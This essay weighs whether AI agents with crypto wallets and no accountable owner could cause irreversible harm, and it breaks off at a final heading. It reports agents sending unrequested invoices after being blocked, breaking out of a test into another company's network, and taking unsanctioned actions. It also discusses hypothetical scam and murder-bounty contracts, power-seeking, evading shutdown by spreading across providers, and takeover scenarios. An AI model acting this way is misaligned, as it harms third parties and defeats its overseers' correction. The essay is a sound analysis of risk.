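From these properties Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm.

- **Autonomy** is their name for harm that people cannot easily stop or undo. It includes fraud on the blockchain itself and crimes that the agent pays for elsewhere. It also includes innocent activity that funds something worse, such as ordinary trading whose profits pay for a cyberattack.
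- **Anonymity** covers harm that nobody can trace to a particular agent. Investigators cannot shut down an agent they cannot find, and researchers cannot count how often agents cause harm of this kind.
- **Automaticity** is the use of guaranteed payment to recruit helpers. Some may be criminals, who seldom trust one another, and others honest suppliers of computing who don't know that their customer is an AI system.

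In the scenario used throughout the argument, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract for a pyramid scheme, which pays early participants from the deposits of later ones. Nobody can take the contract down, so it keeps attracting victims even if somebody switches the agent off. Investigators may not be able to connect the contract to the agent, which could meanwhile publish others. The agent then uses the proceeds to bet that certain politicians will die, and publishes another contract offering a bounty for killing them, which remains payable after the agent is gone.

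The pyramid scheme is more credible than the murder bounty. People already run such schemes on blockchains, and an agent would only need to write and advertise a short program. The bounty would be much harder, because the contract would need a reliable outside source of data to establish that the target had died and that the claimant had caused the death, and the agent would need a model that would commission a murder.

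One of three objections that Marino and Juels raise to their own view is that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. The public ledger can help investigators trace payments. Some smart contracts contain an escape hatch, and Ethereum's users once agreed to roll back its history. Marino and Juels accept that these gaps make the harms milder, and they base many of their proposed defences on them. But they add that a determined user can choose lax exchanges or use mixers such as Tornado Cash.

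Another objection is that people exaggerate the underlying problems of error, misuse and misalignment, or that better training will solve them. Marino and Juels call this reasonable and say no more about it. The last objection is that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, now committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at far greater scale than people, tend to make mistakes and may seek money to pursue other goals.

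Whether the harms are new matters little to someone who has lost their savings. The gaps in the four properties matter more, and they probably constrain agents more than Marino and Juels allow. An agent has regular bills, so a stablecoin is the most convenient money for it to hold, but stablecoins are also the cryptocurrency that issuers can most easily freeze. The agent could hold something harder to freeze, such as Bitcoin, but then a fall in the price could leave it unable to pay for its servers. These risks constrain an agent that has to keep running, but they do little to stop a scam contract, which costs its author nothing once it is on the blockchain.

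### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer

The case of Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent, shows how an ordinary software fault can cause a permanent loss when transactions can't be reversed. Its owner, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, ran it on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for personal agents. He gave it a Twitter account, access to trading services and a wallet containing $50,000, and told it to be itself and have fun. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name, put 5% of the supply in its wallet and assigned it the trading fees. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who begged for money in replies to its posts.

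Then, on Pash's account, the following happened:

1. The name of a tool call exceeded the model supplier's limit of 200 characters. The supplier rejected every further request and the agent stopped.
2. Pash started a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash had bypassed that step.
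3. At his suggestion the agent read its old conversations. It recovered its routine of giving tokens away but not the fact that it already had 52 million of them.
4. A user asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, then worth about $320, for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of its tokens.
5. It checked the balance after the purchase instead of before, took all 52 million tokens for what it had just bought and sent the lot, worth roughly $450,000.

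Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, a news report for CoinDesk, gives the same value and the same request for 4 SOL. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives the loss as $441,000. In Marino and Juels's version, the agent meant to send $100 of SOL, and the mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%. They have probably confused SOL with the agent's own token, since one tip is unlikely to move a major cryptocurrency's price by a third. Only Pash attributes the mistake to the lost session, while the OECD entry attributes it to a misreading of the user's request.

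The $450,000 was also a paper value, because selling 5% of all the tokens at once would have driven the price down. Pash says the publicity then increased trading so much that fees took the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the day.

Nobody had attacked the agent, and its owner could have switched it off at any time, but the transfer was final before he knew about it. A bank might have queried a payment more than a thousand times larger than usual, or tried to recall it, and a simple cap on transfers would have caught the error. The power to stop an agent therefore gives little protection against a single large payment, and this is where the case most clearly supports Marino and Juels.

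### What it takes for an agent to pay its way

Lobstar Wilde began with its owner's money. An agent without a sponsor has to meet a break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as an inequality:

*expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Both sides cover the same period, such as a week. Failed attempts have their own entry because an agent pays for the model whether or not the work succeeds. "Expected" refers to an average, and an agent that makes money on average can still go broke in a bad month unless it has reserves.

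A small difference in earnings can determine whether an AI agent runs out of money or multiplies. For illustration, suppose an agent starts with $500 and costs $20 a day to run. If it earns $15 a day, it loses $5 a day and stops after 100 days. If it earns $30 a day, it saves $10 a day and can give a copy its own $500 after 50 days. If every copy does equally well, the number of agents doubles every 50 days, reaching 128 after 350 days.

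The copies would also compete with one another. Suppose customers spend $1,200 a day on whatever the agents sell. After 250 days there are 32 agents, and each can still earn $30. After 300 days there are 64, and they take in an average of $18.75 each, less than their costs. Growth stops there unless some of them find a different business. In practice they would probably start cutting prices earlier. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a simulation in which rival agents ran neighbouring vending machines. All of them paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. One, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Another agent's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it cut its price to match.

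The example also assumes that each agent keeps what it earns. Qu and colleagues describe two other arrangements. Copies can share a wallet with their developer, who can withdraw the funds they need to keep running, or they can keep private wallets and pay the developer a share of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear first because they make the developer money. If so, the first self-funding agents will probably have a human beneficiary whom investigators could look for.

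The figures in the example have some basis in reported ones. Qu and colleagues cite a model whose maker reported running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. They also cite a developer who said his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. But these numbers come from different systems and from people with a product or a story to promote, so they don't show that any one agent broke even.

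### What agents have earned in tests

The most favourable results come from simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The model must find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and handle late deliveries and refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,181.87. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

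Those balances exclude the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs reports separately. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) of output. Even at 100 million, GPT-6 Astra's profit works out to about $150 per million output tokens, which would also have to cover the cost of the text the model reads. The profit could well have covered the full cost of running the model, but it was earned in a market where a formula generates the customers.

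From early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop for real customers in Anthropic's office. It lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, with newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But a second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

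Claudius still depended on people, who stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and stepped in when it went wrong. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that American law had banned such contracts since 1958. Its customers were also colleagues, most of whom wished it well or were joking. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a machine of their own, they talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

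Tests with less human help have gone worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent ran a working phone app for 24 hours, brought in no new revenue and lost $447. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger test in which seven agents, each on a different model, received $300, a bank account, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours, their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 of their funds and used about $2,800 of model time. Model costs alone were about $133 a day per agent, more than six times the total in the illustrative example. Almost all the agents were idle most of the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

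The agents sent many people unwanted sales messages but were much less successful at selling. One running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and pushed a paid CV service on them. Another, running on Qwen 3.8, offered to audit strangers' software. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it used Stripe, a payment company that emails invoices for sellers, to send 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, the agent called this "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent after complaints and voided the invoices. It could do so because somebody was watching and Stripe allows invoices to be cancelled.

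In December 2026 Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models under stricter rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. They had to offer easy refunds and could not contact strangers uninvited. All 15 businesses lost money:

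| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either. Eleven sales in three days of products that Claude devised itself may even be a promising start. Still, no real business in these tests both ran without human help and covered its costs.

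Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, named four obstacles to self-support:

- Agents had done poorly at complete freelance jobs. In a 2025 benchmark drawn from real projects, a leading agent finished 2.5% of them to a professional standard.
- Few tests measured revenue and running costs together, so a finished task could still be a loss.
- Small errors built up over long jobs, because an agent works from its own earlier output.
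- An agent that rewrote its own instructions or code could break something that had worked before.

The business tests have since begun to fill the second gap, and the rising Vending-Bench scores suggest that the third is shrinking. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent can survive on one narrow trade, or on occasional profitable periods, without being good at business in general, and that it needs to earn less each time the price of computing falls. This seems right, so present losses are a poor guide to the next few years.

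An agent that cannot earn enough honestly might also turn to dishonest or harmful means. In Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues' *Claude Coke* (2026), agents ran small businesses in a simulated economy, and many went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, often in favour of harmful ones such as dealings on the dark web. The setting was artificial, but Qwen's invoices show a similar shift in a real business, even though that agent was not at risk of ceasing to exist. Automaton's agent faces that risk whenever its balance nears zero.

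### Whether a funded agent can still be switched off

An agent can also become rich without running a good business. Lobstar Wilde's fortune came from speculation on a token that strangers had made. Truth Terminal promoted a similar token, and its holdings of that token passed $1 million in value. Qu and colleagues consider this fragile, since most such agents depend on that single source of income. But a lump sum of $300,000 would cover more than six years of model time at the $133 a day that Bottleneck Labs' agents used, provided that the cryptocurrency kept its value. The break-even condition therefore matters less for an agent with a lucky start or a generous donor.

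A wallet lets such an agent pay automatically, but the companies that run its server and its model can still cut it off. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread copies across several providers and countries, so central control limits the number of such agents but doesn't eliminate them. In the illustrative example, however, each agent needs 50 days to fund a copy, so providers could stop the population from growing by shutting down each agent within 50 days, on average. Faster earnings or cheaper computing would give providers less time.

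Lobstar Wilde was far from independent. When its session crashed, it had tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars but no way to restart itself. It sat idle for more than six hours until Pash woke up and opened a new session.

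## The argument that such access leads to catastrophe

Lobstar Wilde sat idle until its owner woke up, and an agent that helpless is no danger to humanity. Buterin's warning to Wen was about later agents, capable enough to do lasting harm and with nobody in a position to correct them. Several writers have argued for parts of this fear. Put together, their case has six premises:

1. AI agents can carry out long plans in the world, or soon will.
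2. Nobody can yet rely on their aims to match what people want.
3. Money, computing and continued operation help with almost any aim, so agents will tend to seek them.
4. Without accountability, nobody corrects their errors in time.
5. Among agents that must pay to survive, those that put survival first will spread.
6. The resulting harm can grow until recovery is impossible.

The argument does not need all six. An agent could have harmful aims because its training went wrong, or because competition for money favoured such agents. Either would be enough if the premises about planning, correction and recovery hold.

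### Premise 1: long plans

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, so METR based this judgement partly on the general trend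 and on information from Anthropic. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The January post, by one of the researchers who devised the time horizon, also gives the best reason for doubt. The time horizon describes how much human labour a model can replace with only even odds of success, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to go wrong at every point in a task. It would finish a 160-hour task about once in a thousand attempts, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

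That calculation is too pessimistic about many kinds of work, because agents now fix a lot of their own errors, and an agent that loses little by failing can try again. It fits a hostile plan better, because an agent that tries to take over a bank's systems and fails has alerted the bank.

Running a business is closer than a software task to what the argument requires, and all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test of December 2026 lost money. So the premise is not yet true if "long plans" means months of work against people who resist. The trend suggests that it will become true, and nobody has identified a barrier that would prevent this.

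### Premise 2: unreliable aims

The obvious reply is that developers train models to have good values, and that the training mostly works. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most present models "pretty well aligned" and would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection more than what the median human would. But evhub is still very worried about later models.

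A model with good aims in almost every situation could still be very dangerous in the few where those aims fail. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gave about a 90% chance that current models strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend in the vast majority of situations. RohanS gave about an 80% chance that, if this is true now, it will also be true of early superintelligent systems, which makes about 72% for both. Even in that world, RohanS thought misalignment would carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

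Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in his reply. He thought most of the danger came from AI systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals, although occasional lapses would make such systems more likely to arise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also disagreed, asked whether the first claim would be true of human slaves as well. A slave may nearly always do what the owner intends, but that is little evidence of what the slave would do if the owner lost power.

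Write access makes rare failures matter more. If an agent behaves well in 99.99% of its actions and takes 10,000 actions a day, it misbehaves about once a day. If it can only edit a draft, a reviewer can correct the mistake afterwards, but if it has access to a company's payment system, a single bad action may cause serious harm. Failures are also not always rare. In a British government cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

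The most detailed public defence of a developer's own models is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It argues that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that a severe misalignment that showed in every context is very unlikely to have escaped Anthropic's tests. Misalignment that appears only in some contexts may well have escaped them, the report says, but monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less sure that those safeguards would work against a model that is secretly misaligned in every context, and rates catastrophic harm in that case only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The company had raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to "low", as a cybersecurity blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

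In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

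The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions. Their finding still connects the first two premises, because if weak capabilities have been keeping these models safe, the models become less safe as they improve, unless alignment or safeguards improve too. Capabilities may already be changing. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

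All this concerns a company that tries hard to train good values into its models and publishes how it checks them. An agent without an owner might run on any downloadable model, including one that someone has retrained to ignore its developer's rules. An essay on self-sovereign agents in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that nobody can simply impose today's imperfect alignment methods on every AI company in the world. The objection that agents have good values trained into them is therefore much stronger for today's typical agent than for the worst one.

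### Premise 3: the pull of resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro gave an early explanation of why an agent with a harmless but mistaken aim would go after money or computing power. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Nobody has told it to protect itself, but it can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid that. It also has reasons to acquire more computers, which would let it search more moves, and to make copies of itself. Omohundro concluded that even a chess robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions.

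The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very clever system need not have wise or kind aims. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. These intermediate goals include survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. On this view, people can predict something about what an advanced agent will do without knowing its final goal.

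Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a set of states with moves between them. A reward function assigns each state a score, and an optimal policy chooses the moves that earn the highest possible score. The power of a state is, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many different reward functions. Suppose the score of each possible ending is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of two endings scores 2/3 on average and the best of three scores 3/4, so a position with three endings open has more power than a position with two.

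In a small example that illustrates the main result, an agent has two moves. One switches it off, leaving one possible ending, and the other keeps it running, leaving three. Of all the ways to assign four different scores to these endings, three quarters put the top score on an ending that requires staying on, which makes staying on optimal. If staying on left 99 possible endings, the share would be 99%. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for a broad class of environments, in which the options after one move contain a copy of the options after the other.

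Four gaps separate this from a prediction about real agents.

- The theorems are about optimal policies, and no trained model has one. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends a version of the result to policies that fall only slightly short of the best, but a language model's behaviour may not be close to optimal for any simple reward.
- "Most" reward functions means most of the ways to shuffle the scores. Developers don't pick at random from these. They try to train in aims under which the model accepts being switched off, and the theorems leave open how often they succeed.
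- More power isn't always better, even in the model. An appendix to the 2019 work gives a case in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, and yet the second move is more often the optimal one. Gathering options can be a detour.
- Keeping options open is different from taking them away from people. An agent alone in a maze can have a great deal of power in Turner's sense without harming anyone.

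So the theorems support Omohundro's and Bostrom's intuition that, in the abstract, avoiding shutdown helps achieve most goals, but they don't show that training produces agents with such goals.

A practical objection is that agents cost money to run. Hyperdimensional calls this cost the only thing intrinsic to AI that prevents agents from copying themselves without limit. Acquiring resources also takes effort that an agent could put into its task. An agent asked to reorder printer paper would have no good reason to buy a server farm first. The incentive to acquire resources should be strongest for agents that have open-ended goals and run for a long time, and weak for agents with a small job and a deadline.

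The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Hyperdimensional points out that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and reached another company's network, they did not copy their own weights or look for replacement computing, which would have been sensible steps for an agent trying to survive. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents that summer as working together to obtain resources and internet access, but sometimes sacrificing themselves. The agents apparently sought whatever would help with their current task, which did not always include their own survival.

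But an agent that has to pay its own running costs also has a reason to seek money that other agents don't. Automaton's designer wrote the need for money into the program, so Omohundro's reasoning is hardly needed to predict that it will seek money. For agents of this type, the premise that they will seek resources is close to true by construction, but it is uncertain how much they will try to get beyond what they need for their next bill.

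### Premise 4: errors without correction

Buterin's reply to Wen is mainly about this premise. In a post on X on 19 February 2026, which ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces in part, he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs". He wrote that, for now, this produced AI that generated slop instead of solving useful problems for people. He warned of an irreversible outcome from the same distance once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

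Buterin did not define feedback distance, but a natural reading is the time and number of steps between an AI's action and a human judgement that changes what it does next. The distance is short when a programmer reads each edit before accepting it. It is longer when an owner checks the logs once a week, and it has no limit when nobody can change the agent. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* interprets him as saying that a longer feedback loop gives a system more room to pursue the wrong objective.

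Delay in correcting an AI agent does more harm if the agent can copy itself. Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake a day and doesn't recognise it as a mistake. After 350 days it has made 350. If it also copies itself, so that the number of agents doubles every 50 days, the agent and its copies will have made 6,350 mistakes in that time, more than half of them in the last 50 days. Someone able to correct the first agent in its first week could have prevented nearly all of them.

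Buterin also complained that Automaton was not sovereign at all, because it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that Wen was encouraging people to ignore their dependence on such companies, the attitude that "Ethereum is at war with", as Cryptorank quotes him. But that dependence also allows somebody to intervene. Freeing Automaton from the large AI companies would answer this complaint but make his complaint about feedback more serious. The two are consistent only if Buterin wants AI to be controlled by the people who use it, rather than by a company or by itself. Other remarks suggest that he does. In January 2025 he had contrasted "independent self-replicating intelligent life", which he called AI done wrong, with "mecha suits for the human mind", which extend what a person can do.

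Defenders of autonomous agents can reply that markets, as well as human overseers, can correct an agent. A shop that sends the wrong goods loses customers whether or not a human manages it, and the lost income will soon affect an agent that pays its own bills. This feedback may arrive faster than a committee's. Human oversight is also often poor. For example, a purchasing manager may approve every order without reading it.

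The reply works for errors that the agent's customers notice and can punish by going elsewhere, but much of the harm that people worry about falls on others. A buyer of cheap advertising may be happy with an agent that sends ten million unwanted emails, and the buyer's money then pays for more of them. Competitors could expose such an agent if honesty gave them an advantage, but they could equally copy it. Something outside the market therefore has to correct harm to third parties, and an unaccountable agent is not subject to that correction.

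### Premise 5: selection for survival

The premises so far concern a single agent. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers populations. Natural selection can occur without genes or living things, wherever three conditions hold, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds survive or multiply more than others. Traits that help their bearers spread then become more common, whether or not anybody wants them to.

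Hendrycks expects AI to meet these conditions through ordinary competition. Companies and armies will adopt the systems that get the most done, give them more freedom because supervision is slow, and drop the ones that hold back. Over time this would favour AI systems that are good at gaining influence and protecting themselves, even if every developer would have preferred gentler ones.

Automaton is unusually close to a deliberate version of this process. Conway Research writes in its documentation that "selection pressure decides which lineages survive". However, Automaton meets some of Hendrycks's conditions better than others.

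| Condition | How far Automaton meets it |
|---|---|
| Individuals differ | Fully: agents start with different instructions, and each can rewrite its code and add skills |
| Later ones resemble earlier ones | In part: a parent writes its copy's first instruction, but the model behind both comes from an outside supplier and doesn't change when an agent succeeds |
| Some survive or multiply more | Weakly in February 2026, when Wen was paying many of the bills, and strongly if the subsidies stop |

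The weak resemblance between generations matters because much of an agent's character comes from its model. If a thousand Automatons run on the same Claude model, selection can change their instructions, code and line of business, but not the values Anthropic trained into the model. Selection could still favour agents that switch to a less scrupulous model, since Automaton offers several.

Automaton's three laws, which put avoiding harm above survival, are meant to stop agents from evolving in a dangerous direction. Only a person editing the program can change the laws' wording, but agents' interpretations of them can still evolve. The laws forbid spam, but an agent in one of Bottleneck Labs' tests described sending invoices to strangers as a legitimate sales action, and two Automatons might disagree about what counts as spam. The documentation instructs an agent to "accept death rather than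 violate Law One". If scrupulous agents do this and less scrupulous ones find an excuse not to, the laws remove the best-behaved agents from the population.

How quickly unscrupulous agents would overtake scrupulous ones depends on how much faster they multiply. Suppose that scrupulous agents double every 60 days and unscrupulous ones every 50, and that anything limiting the total affects both kinds equally. The ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous agents then doubles only every 300 days. If the ratio started at one to a hundred, unscrupulous agents would need more than five years to draw level. If cheating instead halved the doubling time, from 100 days to 50, they would need less than two years. Selection at these rates is slow enough for people to notice and interrupt, provided that somebody is counting the agents and has the means to act.

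The premise is also worded too strongly. Selection rewards agents that survive, whatever their goals. An agent focused on serving its customers might outlast one focused on its own balance. MEXC (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange, describes the dispute between Wen and Buterin as being about survival as a goal in its own right, perhaps ranked above the task. That goal is only one possible result of selection.

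Hyperdimensional predicts that competition among self-funded agents will drive down the price of online piecework until it covers only their running costs. That counts against the premise, because the agents couldn't fund copies of themselves. But thin margins also support the premise, because small savings then determine which agents survive, and agents can save by skipping safety checks. The essay also predicts that many such agents will turn to crime, because it sometimes pays better.

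Humans also do much of the selecting. Breeders made dogs tamer than their wolf ancestors by choosing which animals had offspring. Similarly, developers retire models that behave badly, customers avoid agents that cheat them, and server companies can refuse to host such agents. As long as people choose in this way, selection may well produce tamer agents. Selection becomes dangerous when nobody can remove an agent that pays its bills, so the premise about selection depends heavily on the premise about correction.

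### Premise 6: harm past the point of recovery

People recover from fraud, spam and bankruptcies, even on a large scale, so these are not a catastrophe in the sense Buterin meant. The last premise holds only if an agent's misconduct can lead to a condition that humanity cannot repair. Writers on the subject have described two ways this could happen.

**Sudden seizure.** Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues set out the classic version of the argument in *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level and may pass it quickly. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go from nothing and within days played better than any person. They also think that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue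 goals and that these would very probably be the wrong ones, so they expect human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like present methods.

To show that this is urgent, Bensinger and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and that his own estimate of the existential threat is above 50%. These figures reflect an eminent expert's alarm, but they are not measurements of the risk.

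In this scenario, an agent with write access would behave well while it gathered credentials, money and computing power, because open hostility would get it shut down. It would act against humans once it expected to win. Until then, even a long record of good conduct would not distinguish it from a safe agent, which makes the scenario hard to test.

**Gradual loss of influence.** In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe without any moment of takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests reasonably well partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. This gives people leverage, because they can strike, refuse to buy or refuse to fight.

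As AI takes over work that people do, people lose leverage over the institutions that depend on them. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, much as some oil states can neglect theirs. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others, because companies with large automated profits can lobby for laws that suit them. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it, but people might end up unable to afford necessities or to influence the institutions that decide their future.

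Write access without accountability would speed up the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since an agent that owns property and keeps its profits takes economic power directly from humans. But the same process could happen entirely through AI systems that have owners, obey instructions and pass every audit. Requiring each agent to answer to somebody would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

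The objection to both routes is that institutions are resilient. People control the power stations, the armies and the courts. Banks recover from frauds, and societies have adapted to the steam engine and the computer. An agent that tried to seize resources would face opposition from people and from other AI systems working for them. Legislatures could also tax the wealth that automation produces long before citizens became powerless.

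This objection to the sudden-seizure scenario is strong for agents of about today's ability, which struggle to keep a small business solvent. It is weaker for a system that far exceeds human experts in every field, because the institutions' past successes were against human-level opponents. Rival AI systems would help only if they were not misaligned in similar ways.

The objection is weaker against the gradual route. Legislatures adapted to steam power partly because industrial workers became numerous, organised and necessary. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions respond to people because they need them. If that is right, the objection relies on the mechanism they expect to fail. But they may be wrong. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in rich democracies although employers no longer need them, which suggests that votes and rights can protect people whose labour has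 lost its value. Nobody knows whether that protection would survive if almost everybody were in the same position.

Hyperdimensional considers human extinction unlikely, but a loss of control entirely possible if governments and companies don't act. It considers self-sovereign agents inevitable and compares them to a new species entering an ecosystem, where some species prey on others and some are useful to them. Whether predatory or useful agents prevail would depend on laws and institutions.

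### The case for not building such agents

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They define an agent as a system that combines intelligence with goals of its own and the means to act on the world. They propose instead a "Scientist AI" that would use its intelligence to understand the world, without the goals or the means to act. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and honestly state how uncertain its answers are.

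Such a system could speed up research. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if that likelihood is above some threshold. Bengio and colleagues try to build systems without goals, rather than make an agent's aims reliable. Of the six premises, the one about seeking resources does not apply to these systems, because they have no use for money.

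Even if designers build a system only to answer questions, another developer could make it choose actions by adding simple scaffolding of the kind that turned language models into agents. So the proposal needs control over who can use the system and for what, as well as a safe design. Economic pressure also works against the proposal, because customers want AI that does the job, not just AI that gives advice.

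In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face reach a similar conclusion by ranking systems according to how much control people give up to them. The scale goes from models that have no effect on how a program runs, through models that choose tools or decide on the next step, to models that write and execute new code on their own initiative. The risks to safety, privacy and security grow at each level. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents at the lower levels are often useful, but they think the highest level is not worth the risk.

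One example used to support this argument comes from 1980, when American warning systems wrongly indicated that some 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Officers checked other sources and found that the alarm was false. A fully automated response would not have included that check. The case directly supports the premise about correction, and it shows that an AI could cause a catastrophe through a mistake at a critical moment, even without bad aims.

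However, the scale measures what a model can do without asking, not whether anyone can stop it. A programming agent that writes and runs its own code overnight on a company's server would rank near the top, even though its owner can switch it off in the morning. A simple trading program that nobody can alter would rank near the bottom. Mitchell and colleagues' rule would therefore forbid many agents that people now use every day with tolerable results, while allowing some that no one can stop. Their own example better supports a narrower rule against agents that no one can correct.

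Neither proposal binds people who disagree with it. The Hyperdimensional essay describes meeting people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe software cannot be dangerous. A norm among responsible developers would still reduce the number of such agents and the quality of the models available to them.

### Which premises carry the most weight

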